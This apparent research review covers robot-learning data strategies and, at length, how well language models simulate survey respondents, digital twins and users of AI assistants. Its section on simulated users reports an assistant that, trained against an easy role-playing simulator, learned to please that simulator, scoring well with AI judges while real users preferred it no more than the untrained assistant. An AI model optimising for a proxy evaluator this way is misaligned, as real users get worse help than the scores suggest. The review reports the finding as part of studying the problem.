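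Others expect robots to train more in simulation. Koetsier's *Here's A $32 Million Bet That Robots Don't Need A Billion Dollars* (2026) contrasts a small investment in that idea with the robot company Figure's billion-dollar plan to collect recordings. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) proposes turning each real scene into many simulated variations. Kyle Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, expects robots to be trained as language models are, first on human recordings and then by reinforcement learning, in physics simulators that reconstruct real scenes. He argues that people can't keep correcting robots by hand for every new task.

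Vedder's plan depends on simulating contact accurately enough, which Goldberg considers a grand challenge. Goldberg would rather combine learning with conventional engineering so that robots can start useful work sooner and collect data as they go. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of robot data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. This approach records real failures, but it starts with tasks that robots can already do fairly well.

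The evidence favours simulation for teaching robots to walk. For handling soft objects, recorded experience has produced more impressive results on real robots, although the tests differ too much to compare directly. The evidence for handling rigid objects falls between these two cases, and *Zero-HLM* suggests that a simulation built from a real scene can replace many demonstrations of that task.

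### What language models contribute

Language models help most with the parts of robot training that people can describe in words. They can break "tidy the kitchen" into steps, suggest new tasks to practise and describe what happens in a recording. Xu and colleagues used a vision-language model to label their recordings, then had people check the labels.

Language models can also write reward code for reinforcement learning, such as a program that gives a simulated robot points for walking at the right speed and subtracts points for falling or wasting energy. In *Zero-HLM*, an AI agent built the simulated scenes. It placed the furniture, chose masses and friction coefficients, and checked that cabinets opened and that objects fell when released. These checks can catch obvious errors, but the friction coefficients are still estimates until someone tests the real surfaces.

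The model itself can be a starting point for a robot policy. Xu and colleagues built their policy on a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, which could already recognise objects and understand instructions. Vedder reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can control robots on basic tasks without further training. He attributes this to the first-person video and teleoperation recordings in its training data.

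## Simulated people compared with real ones

A language model should be better at simulating people's answers than their hand movements, because people write a lot about what they think, want and buy, but seldom about how hard they grip a glass. Developers want to use simulated people to train and test AI assistants, and researchers hope to replace some surveys and experiments with them. The best models now predict average answers about as well as a poll of a few dozen people. They are less reliable at predicting individuals, and the populations they simulate vary less than real ones.

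### How a model stands in for a person

The simplest method is to put a demographic description in the prompt, such as "a 45-year-old nurse in Ohio who votes Republican", and have the model answer a survey question as that person. Repeating this with many descriptions produces a "silicon sample". Argyle, Busby and colleagues introduced the method in *Out of One, Many* (2022). They gave GPT-3 descriptions of real respondents to the American National Election Study, and the simulated answers correlated with the real ones at 0.90 to 0.94, according to *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026). Argyle and colleagues thought a good description could make a model reproduce a group's opinions, but did not claim it could simulate a particular individual.

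To simulate an individual, researchers also give the model an interview transcript or the person's answers to hundreds of other questions. The result is often called a digital twin. They can also fine-tune a model on people's past answers so that it learns how opinions vary with background. If researchers need only the totals, the model can estimate what percentage of a population would choose each option without role-playing individuals.

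### Predicting individuals

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. A language model then read each transcript and answered questions from the General Social Survey as that person. Since people don't always give the same answer twice, the researchers repeated the survey two weeks later and compared the model with each person's own consistency:

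relative accuracy = share of answers the model matched / share of answers the person repeated

*Identity from the Outside* (2026) gives the original 2024 result as 85% for agents built from interviews and about 70% for agents built from demographics. Park and colleagues revised the study in November 2026, using Claude Opus 5.5 for the simulations and a smaller Qwen model for fine-tuning. The last column of the table shows each new result divided by people's own consistency.

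| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched (%) | Relative accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3 | 75 |
| Demographic description | 60.4 | 76 |
| Interview | 69.4 | 87 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8 | 92 |
| The same, with a fine-tuned model | 75.2 | 95 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5 | 100 |

Relative accuracy makes weak predictions look good, because predicting the most common answer for everyone already scores 75%. The demographic description added only about one point, so nearly all the gain over that baseline came from what people had said about themselves. Relative accuracy can also exceed 100%. Someone who says yes 80% of the time gives the same answer on two occasions only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a model that always predicts yes is right 80% of the time.

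A team at Columbia University got much weaker results on a wider range of questions. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) published the answers of more than 2,000 people to over 500 questions, for building digital twins. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) then compared the same people's answers in 19 new studies with those of their twins. The studies covered 164 outcomes, from sharing misinformation to accepting hiring by algorithm. Answers scored higher the closer they were to the person's own, with distance measured as a fraction of the scale. The twins averaged 74.8%, compared with 74.6% for a model given only demographics, 73.4% for one given no information about the person and 62.9% for random answers.

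Peng and colleagues also measured how well the twins captured differences between people, such as who would be most willing to share an article. The correlation between twins and people averaged 0.20, compared with 0.15 when the twins were given only demographics, so the detailed answers helped only a little. Most of these twins ran on GPT-4.1, and no other model they tried, including Gemini 3 Pro, raised the correlation above 0.23. The questions probably explain part of the contrast with Park and colleagues' results. The General Social Survey covers politics, religion and family, which tend to come up in a long interview about someone's life, whereas many of the Columbia studies put people in unfamiliar situations.

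### Predicting averages

Errors about individuals can cancel out in an average, so a model can be useful to a pollster even if it can't predict any one person. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, express a model's accuracy as the number of randomly chosen people who would predict the population's answers equally well:

r = V/G

G is the model's average squared error, summed over the answer options, and V is the variance of a single person's answer. For a question that splits a population 60 to 40, V is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. If the model predicts 53 to 47, its squared error is 0.07² + 0.07² = 0.0098, so its prediction is about as accurate as a survey of 0.48/0.0098, or about 49, randomly chosen people.

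On 250 poll questions from October and November 2026, after all sixteen models had finished training, the models' predictions were as accurate as polls of between 7 and 49 people. A poll of 1,000 people would typically miss a 60–40 split by only 1.5 percentage points. Combining all sixteen models only matched a poll of 50 people, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. On older surveys, when the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best missed in the same direction 93% of the time, so agreement between models is poor evidence that they are right.

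Models can also predict which version of a message will change people's answers most. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024, with a later version in *Nature* in 2026), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 US survey experiments. Its predictions had a 0.85 correlation with the 476 real effects, at least as good as human forecasts. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out that GPT-4 ranked the effects well but predicted them to be about twice their real size. The correlation doesn't reveal this, because doubling every prediction leaves it unchanged. But the number of participants an experiment needs is proportional to 1/(effect size)², so a researcher who relied on the doubled figure would recruit only a quarter of the people needed.

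### The right average with too little variety

Suppose 100 people say how long they want an assistant's answers to be, from 1 (a single sentence) to 5 (several pages), and a model simulates 100 more.

| Preferred length | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Simulated people | 0 | 5 | 90 | 5 | 0 |

Both groups average exactly 3, but the standard deviation is 1.41 for the real people and 0.32 for the simulated ones. A model trained on the simulated answers would learn that nobody wants a single sentence or several pages, although 40 of the 100 real people do. An assistant that always wrote medium-length answers would suit 90% of simulated users and 20% of real ones. Simulating a million more people in the same way would not restore the missing preferences. Rare cases can disappear gradually when models train on their own output for generations,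 but here common preferences are missing from the first round.

The narrow spread also exaggerates experimental effects, which psychologists usually measure in standard deviations. If a new design raises the average preferred length by 0.2 points, the effect is 0.14 standard deviations among the real people and 0.63 among the simulated ones. In five experiments that Park and colleagues repeated, simulations based on demographics overstated effects by a median factor of 8.2. Using interviews and survey answers reduced this factor to 4.9, partly by making the spread more realistic.

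Simulated answers often vary less than real ones, and the example is not an extreme case. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found that on World Values Survey questions in Singapore, simulated samples had on average only 24% of the real standard deviation. The figure was 70% for homosexuality, which the model seemed to treat as the one contested moral issue. The Columbia twins varied less than people on 154 of the 164 outcomes, despite the detail in their prompts. In the study by Park and colleagues, the spread was 70% of the real one when the model was given demographics, and 87% when it was given interviews and survey answers. The cause is uncertain. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites evidence that training on human feedback makes a model's output less diverse, but notes that this doesn't prove the training caused the narrow spread in simulated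 surveys.

Even if a simulated sample had the right spread of answers to each question, it could still combine those answers wrongly. If half of a population wants lower taxes and half wants more public spending, a simulated sample can match both figures while containing far too many people who want both. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) compares whole sets of 100 answers. It divides the distance from real people to the most similar simulated person by the distance to the most similar other real person, using the least well-matched people in each case. A second sample of real people would score about 1.

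On the US part of the World Values Survey, six language models scored 1.20 to 1.28, where lower is better. Drawing each answer separately from the real totals scored 1.16, even though this ignores correlations between answers. A standard statistical model that also reproduced the correlations between pairs of answers scored 1.04. The comparison favours these two simple methods because the researchers fitted them to the answers they had to match. Still, anyone who already has such a survey can generate more realistic respondents without a language model. Larger models and longer reasoning narrowed the gap, but no language model did better than the statistical model.

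### New situations

Peng and colleagues compared famous experiments with new ones that were not in any model's training data. In a classic experiment, the twins showed a strong default effect, the tendency to keep whichever option is preselected. They showed none in a new experiment, although real people did. In the classic experiment, the twins had probably reproduced the published result instead of the behaviour behind it. The twins also answered factual questions almost perfectly and chose more rationally than people, so they would be a poor source of training data about human mistakes.

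Interviews did not solve this problem. When Park and colleagues had people play games for real money, simulations built from interviews and survey answers were no more accurate than predicting the average choice for everyone. A study of health coaching, *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025), suggests one reason. A model's predictions of what people would do were about as good as those of human raters, but both differed from what people did. The raters, like the model, were predicting behaviour they had not observed, and people are often too optimistic about what they will do. Text contains many statements of what people intend to do and far fewer records of what they then did.

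Changes of mind are also hard to simulate. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) recorded how people's beliefs changed after they read online arguments, then built an agent to match each person. Over several rounds, the simulated beliefs drifted away from the human ones, even when the simulations started from real data. More computing power may help with some of these tasks. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) tested 85 models and found that most simulations of opinion and behaviour improved steadily as computing power increased, but the match with human risk aversion did not.

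### Simulated users of AI assistants

Developers already use simulated people to test and train assistants. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compared 451 people with 31 simulators as customers of the same assistant in 165 airline and shopping tasks. The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Simulated customers gave all their details at once and rarely lost patience. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and 1% were brief, compared with 15% and 29% of people's messages.

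The automatic check of success, which compared the final database with the expected one, was also unreliable. People considered the interaction successful in 71% of the cases that failed this check.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured how unrealistic simulated users affect training. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a general-purpose model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat, a large collection of chatbot conversations. Then 283 people used pairs of assistants for writing tasks and chose the better response at each turn.

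The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is no better than chance. The one trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1%. In role-played conversations, however, AI judges scored both at about 88.5 out of 100, up from 68.5 before training. With a third simulator, fine-tuned on later conversations, the first assistant scored 73.0 and the second 82.8. The first had mostly learned to please an unrealistically easy user. Using a larger model as the simulator produced a significantly better assistant only when the simulator had been fine-tuned on conversations with real users.

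Simulators also represent some users better than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated shoppers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that the simulators were least reliable as substitutes for speakers of African American English and Indian English. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) reports that combining simulators that behave differently brings the range of behaviour closer to that of real users. This may work better than combining models to predict a poll, because simulators can differ in style even when they make the same errors about public opinion.

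### Changing views, missing groups and reactions to predictions

Opinions change after a model's training data ends, and a larger model trained on the same text still has no record of those changes. The data also mixes many years, and *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether a model simulates the opinions of one period or a blend of several.

Language models have less training data from groups that write little online. In the comparison by Bang and colleagues, even the best model's answers were only as informative as those of 13 to 17 real people on surveys covering Africa, Latin America and a broad set of countries. The Columbia digital twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.

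People can also change their behaviour because of a prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace this problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an influential economic forecast would alter the economy it described. Suppose that a traffic service announces what share of drivers, p, will take a certain road, and the share that then takes it is

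R(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p

If the service predicts an empty road, 80% of drivers take it. If it then predicts 80%, only 32% do. The only prediction that comes true is 50%, because 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. Economists proved in the 1950s that at least one such prediction exists whenever the response is continuous. But to calculate it, the service has to know how drivers respond to its predictions, and it can't learn that from records made before it began predicting. It can learn by repeatedly publishing a forecast and observing the result, which in this example would approach 50%. Users of an assistant may adapt in a similar way, so a simulator trained on conversations with an old assistant can become less realistic as the assistant changes.

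Horton offers a partial reply in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023). Older economic simulations gave simulated people fixed rules of behaviour, which fail when a new policy changes how real people behave. A language model can reason about the new policy and adjust its answers. This may produce a sensible guess at how drivers would respond to a forecast, but the errors in new experiments and money games are a reason to check it against how real drivers respond.

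### How much real answers help

Interviews and recent surveys can correct some of these errors. In the study by Park and colleagues, the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-predicted political groups was 7.9 percentage points with demographic descriptions and 5.2 points with interviews and survey answers. The gap in people's own consistency was also 5.2 points. The interviews don't have to be long. When the researchers removed a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

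Current data helps most when it is closely related to the question. On weekly US polls, Bang and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 31 people by itself and about 50 when its prompt included the real results for half of the same survey. Recent results from other pollsters barely helped. For subgroups such as young voters, showing the model how the whole population had answered raised its worth from 27 members of the group to 163. A model often makes the same error about a subgroup as about everyone, so the real overall result reveals much of the error. But if the same question had appeared in a poll within the previous five weeks, reusing the old result was worth 286 people.

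Real answers are also worth collecting for every question. A model worth r people and a random sample of n people are together worth n + r people if they are given the best weighting. Interviewing 50 people on each question and adding Claude Fable 5.2's prediction was therefore worth 81 people. Interviewing 100 people on half the questions and simulating answers to the rest, with the real answers in the prompt, was worth 72. Each further interview adds one person to the total, but running the same model again adds almost nothing.
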